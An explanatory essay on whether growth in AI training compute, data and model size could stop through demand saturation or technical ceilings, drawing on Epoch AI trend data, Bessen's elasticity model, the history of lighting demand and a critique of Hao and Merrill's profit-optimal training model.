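# Demand Saturation and Technical Ceilings in Forecasts of AI Compute, Data and Model Size

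## The inputs to AI and the ways their growth can stop

Demand saturation and technical ceilings are two reasons a technology can stop growing. Demand saturation means that the quantity buyers want stops rising, or nearly stops, even as the price falls or the quality improves. A technical ceiling is a limit set by physics or known technology that more money cannot raise. Both matter for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because developers have put exponentially more money and computation into their models for more than a decade, and many forecasters extend those trends into the 2030s.

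An AI input is anything a developer uses to make or run an AI model. Forecasters mostly track four: spending, compute, training data and parameters. Spending, measured in dollars, can mean the purchase price of a computing cluster or the cost of one model, which is much smaller because the cluster is reused for other work after the model is trained. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run uses compute once to produce a model. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce output, uses more compute for every request. Training data for a language model is measured in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

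Simple arithmetic connects compute, data and model size. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a firm that trains a large language model (LLM) and sells its output. It uses the standard approximations that training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of data, and inference about 2. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training run took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

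### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The error here is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, points out a limit of this measure: as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code or be helpful. The best-known scaling law comes from the Chinchilla work of Hoffmann and colleagues:

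L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are fitted constants, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. Hao and Merrill give the fitted exponents as 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, so multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the middle term by slightly more than half, and multiplying the data by ten cuts the last term by slightly less than half.

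Increasing only model size or only training data soon does little to reduce the loss, because the error due to the other remains. For a fixed amount of training compute, Hoffmann and colleagues found the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. Under that rule, compute rises with the square of model size, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and roughly halves the reducible error. The rule considers only training compute. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more data, since it needs less compute for each token of inference.

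The formula has no term for money. Halving the reducible error might open a huge market or go unnoticed by customers. Hao and Merrill built their model because this link between quality and revenue was unclear.

### Four factors behind training compute

The compute used in a training run is the product of four factors: the developer's spending on chips, the operations per second that a dollar buys, the share of those chips used for the run, and the length of the run. Chips seldom reach their peak speed, so a full calculation also includes the fraction of it they achieve. The yearly growth multipliers of these factors also multiply together, and total compute keeps growing as long as their product is above one.

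*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, projects the compute used in each year's largest training run from the investment in its cluster, the cluster's performance per dollar and the run's duration. Its median and conservative scenarios use the same calculation but make different assumptions about investment. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, after which investment grows only 20% a year because power and chips are limited. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion, for example because AI progress has been disappointing.

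Training compute can keep growing after one of its factors stalls. Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into chip speed (1.41 times a year), number of chips (1.69 times) and length of run (1.53 times), which together give about 3.65 times a year. (The direct estimate is 4.2 times; the two differ because different models lack different figures.) If runs stopped getting longer, compute would still grow 1.41 × 1.69 = 2.4 times a year, and its doubling time would rise from a little over six months to a little under ten. After three years, the largest run would have grown about 14-fold instead of 48-fold. This difference is large for a forecaster, though the slowdown would appear as a gentle bend on a logarithmic chart.

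Training runs may soon stop getting longer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for the largest models of their time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. To make up fully for the lost growth in run length, they would have to increase the number of chips per run by about 2.6 times a year instead of 1.7.

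A single training run can use at most 100% of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity, which grows about 2.3 times a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and runs get no longer, that share must grow about 2.2 times a year and will reach 100% in a little under five years. After that, training compute can grow no faster than capacity. Developers would depart from this trend much earlier because they also need computing capacity to serve customers.

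For now, AI developers have room to keep expanding their training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Developers can also move chips from other uses to training. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), though that category includes many experiments besides the final training runs. Epoch AI therefore expects that training runs may keep growing at their current pace for a while, even if longer lead times, the delays between ordering capacity and using it, slow the growth of a developer's total compute stock.

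### How fast the inputs have grown

The table gives Epoch AI's headline rates, most of them from its *Trends in AI* dashboard. The dashboard's November 2026 edition shows chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year. The earlier analysis of the longest runs used 1.35.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Epoch AI page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5× | since 2020 | *Trends in AI* |
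| Cost of training | 3.5× | recent years | *Trends in AI* |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | *Trends in AI* |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | *Trends in AI* |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7× | up to 2025 | *AI in 2030* |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (range 2–6×) | earlier estimate | analysis of the longest runs |

Outsiders have to estimate many of the figures behind the compute trend, and Kaplan writes that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Still, the growth rates are fairly consistent with each other. The cost of a training run already reflects how many chips it uses and for how long, so multiplying cost by performance per dollar should give compute. Cost grows 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar 1.49 times, which implies that compute grows about 5.2 times a year. Most of that growth therefore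 comes from higher spending. If developers froze the cost of their largest runs, better chips alone would still raise training compute by about half each year, but compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

Company accounts also show rising demand for compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. These figures cover all of the companies' computing, including inference.

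Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% interval for its annual growth is 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The slow growth in the first eighteen months could have looked like a technical ceiling.

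Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a developer obtains from a given amount of compute, is much harder to estimate. Researchers measure its growth by how much less compute this year's methods need to match last year's model. The usual estimate has been threefold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found about the same rate using the falling price of running models at a given level of performance. But a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay's best guess was about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it suggested that much of the gain may come from better data instead of better algorithms. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year."

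### Supply, demand and the price of compute

Supply is the quantity that sellers will provide at each price, and demand is the quantity that buyers will take at each price. Hao and Merrill write the demand for a model's output as

p = ω · f(q) − δ · t

where p is the price at which the firm can sell t tokens, q is the model's quality, f is a function that rises with quality, and ω and δ are positive constants. Sales can thus grow for two reasons. A lower price brings in more use of the same model, while a better model makes customers willing to buy more at any price.

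Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to price, as the percentage change in quantity for a one percent change in price. A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is greater than one in size and lowers it if elasticity is less than one. For example, if a seller cuts a price by 10% and customers buy 20% more, elasticity is about 2 and their total spending rises by 8%. If they buy only 5% more, elasticity is about 0.5 and spending falls by more than 5%.

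Performance per dollar for AI chips rises 49% each year, so the price of an operation falls by about a third. For cheaper chips alone to explain a fivefold yearly rise in training compute, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 4. More likely, developers came to want far more compute at any given price because they expected larger models to earn more.

That expectation makes the demand for compute a derived demand, one that exists only because somebody can sell or use the product made with it, just as a baker wants flour because people buy bread. But a developer can buy compute years before the product is on sale. According to Downing, serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026, so most of the company's demand for compute depended on future products.

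### Six causes of a stall

The cause of a stall matters to forecasters because it determines what happens next and which evidence would give early warning. A new factory can restart growth if supply was the limit, but not if buyers already have enough.

Demand saturates when customers have enough of a product and don't buy more even if the price falls, as when a household with a washing machine doesn't buy a second at half price. In AI, this would happen if existing models already did customers' work well enough. *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a break in the trends. It does not list demand saturation, though that would presumably worsen investor sentiment.

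A technical ceiling is a limit that more spending cannot raise, given physics and known technology. Boiling water in an open pot at sea level stays at 100 °C however high the gas is turned up, but a pressure cooker can make it hotter, so the definition has to include technology as well as physics. In AI, the stock of good text that people have written may be such a ceiling, since money cannot increase how much was written in the past. Synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training, may turn out to be a way past it.

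More money can relieve a supply bottleneck, but only after new capacity has been built. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures.

A funding limit stops growth when buyers want more and suppliers could provide it, but nobody will finance the purchase. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that this is unlikely to stop the growth of AI compute in the near term. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. However, this is a single case, and Google and the chip company Broadcom, which profit from the programme, backed much of the debt.

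One input can replace another, as LED bulbs let a household light the same rooms with less electricity. Algorithmic efficiency could reduce the need for compute in the same way. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match last year's capability with a third of the compute. So far, developers have mostly used the savings to build better models, so efficiency and compute have grown together.

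AI companies could also deliberately limit growth that they are able to continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that they agree on "common limits", based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, with audited disclosures. In the paper's illustration, a company's share drops from 64% to 19% while it keeps all its chips. If the company's total compute grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, as the world's capacity does, the amount spent on making models more capable would return to its earlier level in about a year and a half.

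## How buyers come to want no more of a product

Demand for a product saturates when a lower price no longer opens up many new uses for it. In 1844, Jules Dupuit pointed out that people value a good differently depending on what they do with it. When stone gets cheaper, its existing buyers benefit, and other people start using it instead of brick or to pave roads. The economist James Bessen built on this idea in *Automation and Jobs* (2017) to explain why demand can respond strongly to price at first and hardly at all later.

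### Bessen's model

Take cloth as an example. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to a consumer, who will buy the cloth for it even at a high price. Curtains are worth less, so they have to wait until cloth is cheaper. Bessen ranks all the uses by their value v and writes f(v) for the amount of cloth that uses of value v require. The consumer buys cloth for every use worth more than the price p, so the quantity demanded is

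D(p) = 1 − F(p)

where F(p) is the share of all possible uses that are worth less than p. The 1 stands for the amount the consumer would take if cloth were free. With income held fixed, the size of the price elasticity is

ε = p · f(p) / (1 − F(p))

Here f(p) measures how many uses the consumer values at about the current price, and so how many a small price cut would add. The denominator measures how many uses the consumer already buys for. As the price falls, p shrinks and the denominator grows. Once the price falls below the range where most uses are concentrated, f(p) shrinks too, and further cuts add very little.

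Suppose a product has 100 possible uses, each needing one unit, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10. At price p, the elasticity of demand is then p / (10 − p).

| Price | Units bought | Total spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | $160 | 4 |
| $5 | 50 | $250 | 1 |
| $2 | 80 | $160 | 0.25 |
| $1 | 90 | $90 | 0.11 |

Halving the price from $8 to $4 triples sales, from 20 units to 60, but halving it from $2 to $1 raises sales by only an eighth. Spending peaks at $5, where the elasticity is one. Below that price, each further cut reduces spending even though buyers still take more units. A forecaster who tracks spending would therefore see saturation earlier than one who tracks quantities.

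Bessen proves that elasticity falls from above one to below one for uniform, normal, lognormal and exponential distributions of value. In all four, people would take only a finite amount at a price of zero. If every halving of the price instead doubled the number of worthwhile uses, elasticity would stay at one and demand would never saturate. Finding out which description fits a real product requires a long price history.

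### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen fitted the lognormal version of the model to per-person consumption of three products in the United States and estimated the elasticity at the start and end of the data.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

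During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Bessen explains in *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had only one set of clothing. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full closets and were using cloth for draperies and upholstery. Cloth kept getting cheaper, but people no longer bought much more of it in response.

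Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, calls the individual elasticities "very rough". Bessen mostly used output per hour of labour in place of price, partly because there was no suitable price series for cars. For cotton and steel, where price data exist, productivity and the ratio of wages to price moved closely together. Substitutes may also explain some of the decline, since steel faced more competition from aluminium after the 1970s. But a simpler test also rejected a constant elasticity for all three products, and the decline is too large for moderate errors to reverse.

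The measure of quantity matters for forecasts of AI. Bessen counted yards of cloth, tons of steel and numbers of vehicles without adjusting for quality, so a car sold in 2007 counts the same as one sold in 1910. The low final elasticity means that lower prices no longer lead people to buy many more cars, though they may still pay extra for better ones. Similarly, the number of tokens customers want could level off while their spending on better models continues to rise.

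### Three centuries of lighting

The price of light has fallen even further than the price of cloth, and the record covers a longer period. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) reconstructed the price and use of light in Britain from 1711 onwards, measured in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens, so the 1,100 lumen-hours that the average person used in 1800 equal one candle burning for about 85 hours. The last column of the table is their price multiplied by use per person and divided by income per person.

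| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (£ of 2000) | Use per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Share of income spent on light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 14,500 | 1.3 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 13,000 | 0.2% |

Use of light per person grew more than 200-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth. If demand had had an elasticity of one with respect to both price and income, the share of income spent on light would have stayed constant, and use per person would have grown a little less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth.

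Fouquet and Pearson separated the effects of price and income by estimating both elasticities over every fifty-year window in the record. Their estimate for each year is the average across the windows that include it. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, fell below one around 1900 and was 0.6 in the 2000s. The income elasticity, the percentage change in use for a one percent change in income, rose from about 0.7 in the late eighteenth century to 3.3 in the 1880s, then fell to 1.0 by 1950 and 0.3 in the 2000s.

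The nineteenth-century rise in elasticity does not fit Bessen's model with a fixed set of uses, in which elasticity can only fall as the product gets cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that gas and kerosene lamps improved lighting past a threshold, creating uses that had hardly existed before, such as working, studying and socialising after dark. The exact peak is uncertain, because they left out implausible negative income elasticities for time windows covering roughly 1850 to 1870, and they concede that the estimates may be artefacts of their method. But the growth in consumption leaves little doubt that demand was much more elastic in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth.

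Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World’s Appetite for Light*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They combined the British history with recent estimates from countries around the world and fitted a single formula:

use of light per person = 0.0072 × income per person / price of light

The formula implies that people everywhere spend about 0.72% of their income on light. If their income doubles or the price of light halves, they use twice as much light (both elasticities equal one), with no saturation. *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand*, a later presentation by Tsao, Saunders and colleagues (2010), reports that the formula explains 98.6% of the variation in the data.

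Some large errors are hard to see in that close fit, because light use in the data varies by a factor of more than 100,000. Britons in 1900 used almost three times as much light as the formula predicts, and in 2000 they used less than half the predicted amount. In Tsao and colleagues' figures, Britons spent about 2.1% of their income on light in 1900 and 0.3% in 2000. Fouquet and Pearson found the same pattern, which is unsurprising because the British data came from their 2006 paper, *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*. Tsao and colleagues put British light use in 2000 at 46 million lumen-hours per person, while Fouquet and Pearson's 2012 paper puts it at 13 million. Even the higher figure implies that use grew much more slowly in the twentieth century than the formula predicts.

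The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsao and colleagues measured an average relationship across centuries and countries, while Fouquet and Pearson measured how the elasticity changed within one country. An elasticity above one in one century and below one in the next can average out near one. The recent elasticity is more useful for forecasting the next ten years.

The international data do show that demand saturates at different levels in different countries. In 2001 the average American used 136 million lumen-hours of light, about three times the higher British figure. Light cost about the same in both countries and American incomes were only about 40% higher, so differences in buildings and habits presumably account for much of the gap.

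### The Jevons effect

In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that each improvement in the efficiency of steam engines "will only accelerate anew the consumption of coal". When an input becomes more productive and people end up using more of it, economists call the result the Jevons effect, or backfire.

Whether greater efficiency raises or lowers the use of an input depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. If one unit of the input produces A units of output, then producing D units of output takes D / A units of the input. If the input is the product's only cost and sellers pass on all their savings, a 1% gain in efficiency changes the use of the input by about (ε − 1)%. Use therefore rises if ε is above one and falls if it is below one.

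With Fouquet and Pearson's elasticity estimate of 1.7 for the 1860s, a doubling of lamp efficiency would have led people to use about 3.2 times as much light and 62% more fuel. With their estimate of 0.6 for the 2000s, the same doubling would raise the use of light by about 52% and cut the energy needed by 24%. Extra use still offsets some of the potential saving, which economists call a rebound. A rebound above 100% means that total energy use rises, and is called a Jevons effect. Rebounds tend to be larger where people have many unmet needs. Fouquet and Pearson cite a review by Greening and colleagues that put the rebound for household lighting at 5–20%, and an estimate by Roy of 50–200% for poor rural households in India.

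Bessen derived the same condition for labour. While demand for cloth was elastic, textile mills hired more workers even as each worker produced more. Later, American mills making cotton and synthetic cloth cut their production workforce from 350,000 in 1950 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes 71% of that loss to productivity growing faster than demand, and the rest to causes such as trade.

Better algorithms will raise the total compute that AI uses if the elasticity of demand for AI output is above one. Efficiency and compute have grown together so far, but this does not prove that the elasticity is above one, because models also improved over the same years and buyers may have wanted more output at any given price.

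Estimates of savings can also rule out a rebound by assuming that usage stays the same. In *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*, Lee, Donnelly and Phillips (2024) found that LEDs went from 1% of installed lights in 2010 to about 48% in 2020, and that power use per light fell considerably. But they took hours of use for homes from a 2012 study, so their estimate of electricity use would have missed any later increase in how long households left their cheaper lights on. A forecast that divides the current AI workload by expected future efficiency has the same flaw, because it holds the workload fixed.

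### Software agents and human attention

One argument for treating AI differently is that people don't have to read everything models write. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 160,000 tokens. If people had to read all the output, demand would level off at some multiple of that number, even if tokens were free. Software agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, don't have this limit. An agent can write ten versions of a program, test them all and deliver one. It can also pass its output to other agents, so a single request may use far more tokens than the customer sees.

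Agents may also make demand respond more strongly to cheaper compute by removing the cost of human checking. Suppose a task costs $10, of which $1 pays for compute and $9 for a person to check the result, and the elasticity of demand for finished tasks is 2. If the compute needed per task halves, the full cost falls only to $9.50. Customers order about 11% more tasks, and total compute falls by about 45%. If agents could do the task without any human checking, the same improvement would halve the full cost, so customers would order four times as many tasks and total compute would double. Whether efficiency gains increase total compute use, as the Jevons effect predicts, may therefore depend on how much human supervision the work requires.

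Agents don't have fixed hours of attention, but they spend somebody's money, and that person must value the final result. Demand for their tokens is therefore a derived demand, like demand for steel, which few people want for its own sake. Attention doesn't limit demand for steel either, yet the elasticity of that demand fell to 0.16, presumably because buyers had less use for more of the things made from steel. An agent could check a contract a hundred times overnight, but the hundredth check will seldom find anything worth paying for.

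Household and company budgets set another limit. If elasticity stays above one while the price keeps falling, spending takes up a growing share of income, and that share can't exceed 100%. Spending on lighting never came close to this limit. AI could raise the limit by making the economy more productive and increasing incomes, but only by producing things people want.

The reply seems right that a limit exists, but it gives little indication of where the limit lies. Reading time is a poor guide, because agents can do useful work that nobody reads. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where AI meets large unmet needs among people with many different uses for it, and inelastic in markets already close to saturation. Bessen confines this analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets might saturate after that.

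Demand for any one kind of AI work could saturate sooner. Output per hour in American cotton textiles took two centuries to rise 800-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a fixed task falls 800-fold in about six years. Demand for that task could go from elastic to saturated within a decade, and further growth would then depend on new uses, like those that gas and kerosene lamps made possible in Victorian Britain.

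## Why an AI developer may stop wanting larger training runs

A larger training run makes financial sense for a developer only if the better model will earn back the extra cost, and scaling laws make this harder at each step. With exponents of about 0.3 for both parameters and data, ten times the training compute cuts a model's reducible error by about 29%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 29%, but costs ten times as much. The developer stops ordering larger runs when the next one would cost more than it brings in. A chip supplier may see this as weak demand, although it results from a technical property of training.

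Suppose that a $1 billion run produces a model with $10 billion in sales, that sales double with every tenfold increase in the cost of the run, and that inference costs nothing.

| Cost of the run | Sales | Sales minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| $4.8 billion | $16 billion | $11 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $40 billion | −$60 billion |

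In this example, profit peaks when the developer spends about $4.8 billion on a training run, even though customers always want better models and the developer could buy more chips. If the price of compute halved, the most profitable budget would rise to about $6.5 billion.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest current runs cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. The report warns that companies may cut back sharply if such investments fail to generate revenue, creating "a potential ceiling on capability progress". In the terms used here, that cutback would reflect weak derived demand, since developers could still buy a larger run if they thought it would be profitable.

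### How better models bring in revenue

The doubling of sales in the example is an assumption. Hao and Merrill derive the link between training and revenue from customers who each have a quality threshold. A law firm might pay only for a model that almost never invents a citation, while a student can use a weaker one. Hao and Merrill assume that the number of customers with a threshold near q is proportional to 1 / q^(1+γ). Adding up all the customers whose threshold a model meets gives the function f in their demand equation, p = ω · f(q) − δ · t:

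f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

When γ is zero, the formula becomes ln q. The highest price anyone will pay for a token is ω · f(q), so γ determines how much a better model is worth.

| Quality q | f(q) at γ = −1 | f(q) at γ = 0 | f(q) at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.88 |

At γ = −1, every unit of quality adds the same amount to the price. At γ = 0, every doubling of quality adds the same amount. When γ is above zero, the price approaches a maximum as quality rises, so demand saturates. Hao and Merrill rule out values below −1 because returns normally diminish. They treat zero as a reasonable default, with significant uncertainty.

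Quality is the smaller of a size term and a data term:

q = min(a · n^α, b · d^β)

Here n is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens, while a and b measure how well the training methods use each of them. Extra parameters do nothing without the data to match, whereas under the Chinchilla scaling law more of one input can partly make up for a lack of the other. A firm that maximises profit won't pay for a surplus of either, so it keeps the two terms equal. If α = β, data then grows in proportion to parameters, as under the Chinchilla rule.

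The firm's profit is its revenue from selling t tokens, minus the cost of training and inference:

profit = t · (ω · f(q) − δ · t) − (6nd + 2nt) / H

H is the number of operations that a dollar buys (Hao and Merrill call it E). Once the firm has chosen the most profitable number of tokens to sell, this becomes

profit = (ω · f(q) − 2n / H)² / 4δ − 6nd / H

The square appears because a better model sells more tokens at a higher price per token. At γ = −1 and α = 0.3, ten times the compute raises quality by 41% and so roughly doubles revenue. The opening example was therefore the most generous case Hao and Merrill allow.

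### When compute is the limit

The profit equation has no simple exact solution, so Hao and Merrill prove upper bounds on how fast the best training budget can grow. For any γ other than zero, the bound is proportional to

(H / ρ)^((1 − αγ) / (1 + αγ)) · a^(−2γ / (1 + αγ))

where ρ is the number of training tokens per parameter. For γ = 0 they prove a separate bound, proportional to a²H / ρ. The printed proof of the first bound works only for positive γ, and Hao and Merrill expect that both bounds could be tightened.

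A good approximation is available if one leaves out inference costs, which shrink relative to the price of a token as chips improve. The most profitable training budget is then

training spending = (αω² / 4δ) · f(q) · q^(−γ)

At γ = −1, the best budget is about 30% of revenue. It grows as the 3/7 power of the effective compute that a dollar buys, so if better chips or algorithms double that compute, the budget rises by about 35%. At γ = 0, the budget rises only with the logarithm of quality, so steady exponential progress in technology adds about the same number of dollars to it each year. At positive γ, the budget eventually shrinks, because customers will pay almost nothing for further improvement. These results stay below Hao and Merrill's bounds, including for negative γ, where their proof fails.

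Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar balance in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, where half supports $150 billion of revenue and half goes to training. If the company moved another $20 billion into training, each extra dollar would be "worth much less" because returns are logarithmic, and the money might be better spent on engineers or inference. Training takes a third of revenue in this example, close to the 30% above, though Amodei stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

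### When data is the limit

Suppose the developer already trains on all the data it can get, D tokens. Quality can't rise above b · D^β, and the best model is just large enough to reach that level. The run therefore needs a fixed 6nD operations and costs 6nD / H dollars. Cheaper hardware doesn't make a larger run worthwhile, so if chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar, optimal training spending halves.

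With α = β, the best model size is proportional to D, so spending is proportional to D² / H. Spending rises with methods that extract more from each token, because the same data can then support a larger model, and falls with methods that get more out of each parameter.

The strict minimum in the quality formula exaggerates how much cheaper chips would reduce spending. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer short of data can still gain a little from a larger model, so it would spend part of the savings on one. Once lack of data causes most of the remaining error, doubling performance per dollar would cut optimal spending by about 15%, rather than by half as the strict minimum implies.

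Hao and Merrill conclude that if current runs are data-bound, spending is growing faster than is profitable. This holds if the supply of data is fixed. But in their formula compute rises with the square of the amount of usable data, so compute can grow fivefold a year if usable data grows about 2.2-fold (√5). Training datasets grew 2.7-fold a year up to 2025, so the conclusion depends on whether the stock of usable text can support continued growth at the required rate.

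### Is training spending growing too fast?

Hao and Merrill compare their bounds with annual growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard in May 2026: 5 times for training compute, 1.37 times for chip performance per dollar and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency. With α = 0.3, they calculate that profitable training spending can grow at most 7.59 times a year at γ = −1 and 4.11 times at γ = 0. Since the training compute rate of 5 lies between these limits, they conclude that spending is growing too fast to be profitable under their default assumption but could be profitable if γ is about −0.77 or lower.

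This comparison mixes units, because the bounds apply to dollars and the fivefold growth is in operations. Dividing 5 by 1.37 gives spending growth of about 3.6 times a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which studies how long the biggest spenders can keep their lead, makes the same conversion with slightly different numbers and gets 3.57. Epoch AI directly estimates the growth in training costs at 3.5 times. All three figures are below 4.11, so in dollars, Hao and Merrill's bound no longer shows that spending is growing too fast at γ = 0. The break-even value of γ moves from −0.77 to about −0.6.

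The first bound also contains an arithmetic error. At γ = −1 and α = 0.3, the exponents are 1.3 / 0.7 = 1.86 for hardware and 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 for algorithms, so the bound should be 1.37^1.86 × 3^1.43 = 1.79 × 4.80, or about 8.6 times a year.

The two bounds don't meet at γ = 0, either. The first falls to 1.37 times a year as γ approaches zero, but the second is 4.11 times a year at zero. Taken literally, they would allow spending to grow 3.6 times a year when γ is below about −0.6, rule it out between about −0.6 and zero, and allow it again at exactly zero. Demand changes smoothly with γ, so the jump must come from the proofs.

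The most serious problem is how Hao and Merrill treat algorithmic efficiency. They let the product a · b triple each year, but a and b multiply quality, while the threefold figure refers to the compute needed to reach a given quality. Since quality rises only slowly with compute, a threefold saving in compute is equivalent to multiplying a · b by 3^0.3, or about 1.39. The table shows how this changes the results.

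| Yearly growth in the best training budget | γ = −1 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound as printed | 7.59× | 4.11× |
| Upper bound, arithmetic corrected | 8.6× | 4.11× |
| Upper bound, efficiency also converted | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| Approximate solution, efficiency converted | 1.8× | close to 1× |

Actual spending growth of about 3.5 times exceeds every figure in the last two rows. Hao and Merrill's conclusion about γ = 0 therefore still holds, though their own calculation doesn't establish it. But with these inputs, a γ of about −0.77 would not justify current growth, contrary to their suggestion.

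Newer inputs weaken the result at γ = −1. Epoch AI's latest figure for growth in chip performance per dollar, 1.49 times a year, raises the upper bound to 3.4 and the approximate solution to 1.9. Algorithmic efficiency has a larger effect. If it grows tenfold a year, which is the best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter essay described earlier, the optimal budget grows about 3.2 times a year, not much slower than actual spending. At γ = 0, even tenfold annual progress raises the optimal budget by only a roughly constant number of dollars each year.

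All these calculations keep ω and δ constant, so the market grows only when models improve. In practice, companies can take years to start using a model that is already good enough for them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many are struggling to do so. If the number of customers doubles at every level of quality and price, the best training budget at least roughly doubles too. A fast-growing market could therefore justify current spending even at γ = 0. Leaving out this growth probably matters more than the mistakes in arithmetic and units, and it means the calculations can't show that developers are overspending.

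### Rivalry between developers

Hao and Merrill assume a monopoly, but several developers compete at the frontier. A company with rivals can profit from a larger training run by taking their customers, even if the run adds little to the industry's total revenue.

In a hypothetical market, two developers each sell $10 billion of output a year, and a larger training run would cost either of them an extra $4 billion. If both pay for the larger run, total sales grow from $20 billion to $22 billion, split equally. If only one does, it sells $16 billion and its rival sells $6 billion. A monopolist wouldn't spend $4 billion to gain $2 billion in sales. But each of the two rivals gains $6 billion in sales by moving first, or $5 billion by catching up if the other has already moved. Both therefore pay for the larger run, and each ends up $3 billion worse off than if neither had.

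Economists have studied this kind of overspending in patent races since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies their models to AI developers. Amodei also told Patel he expects that companies "will compete to push their research budgets up". In one of his hypothetical examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The company still loses money that year because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

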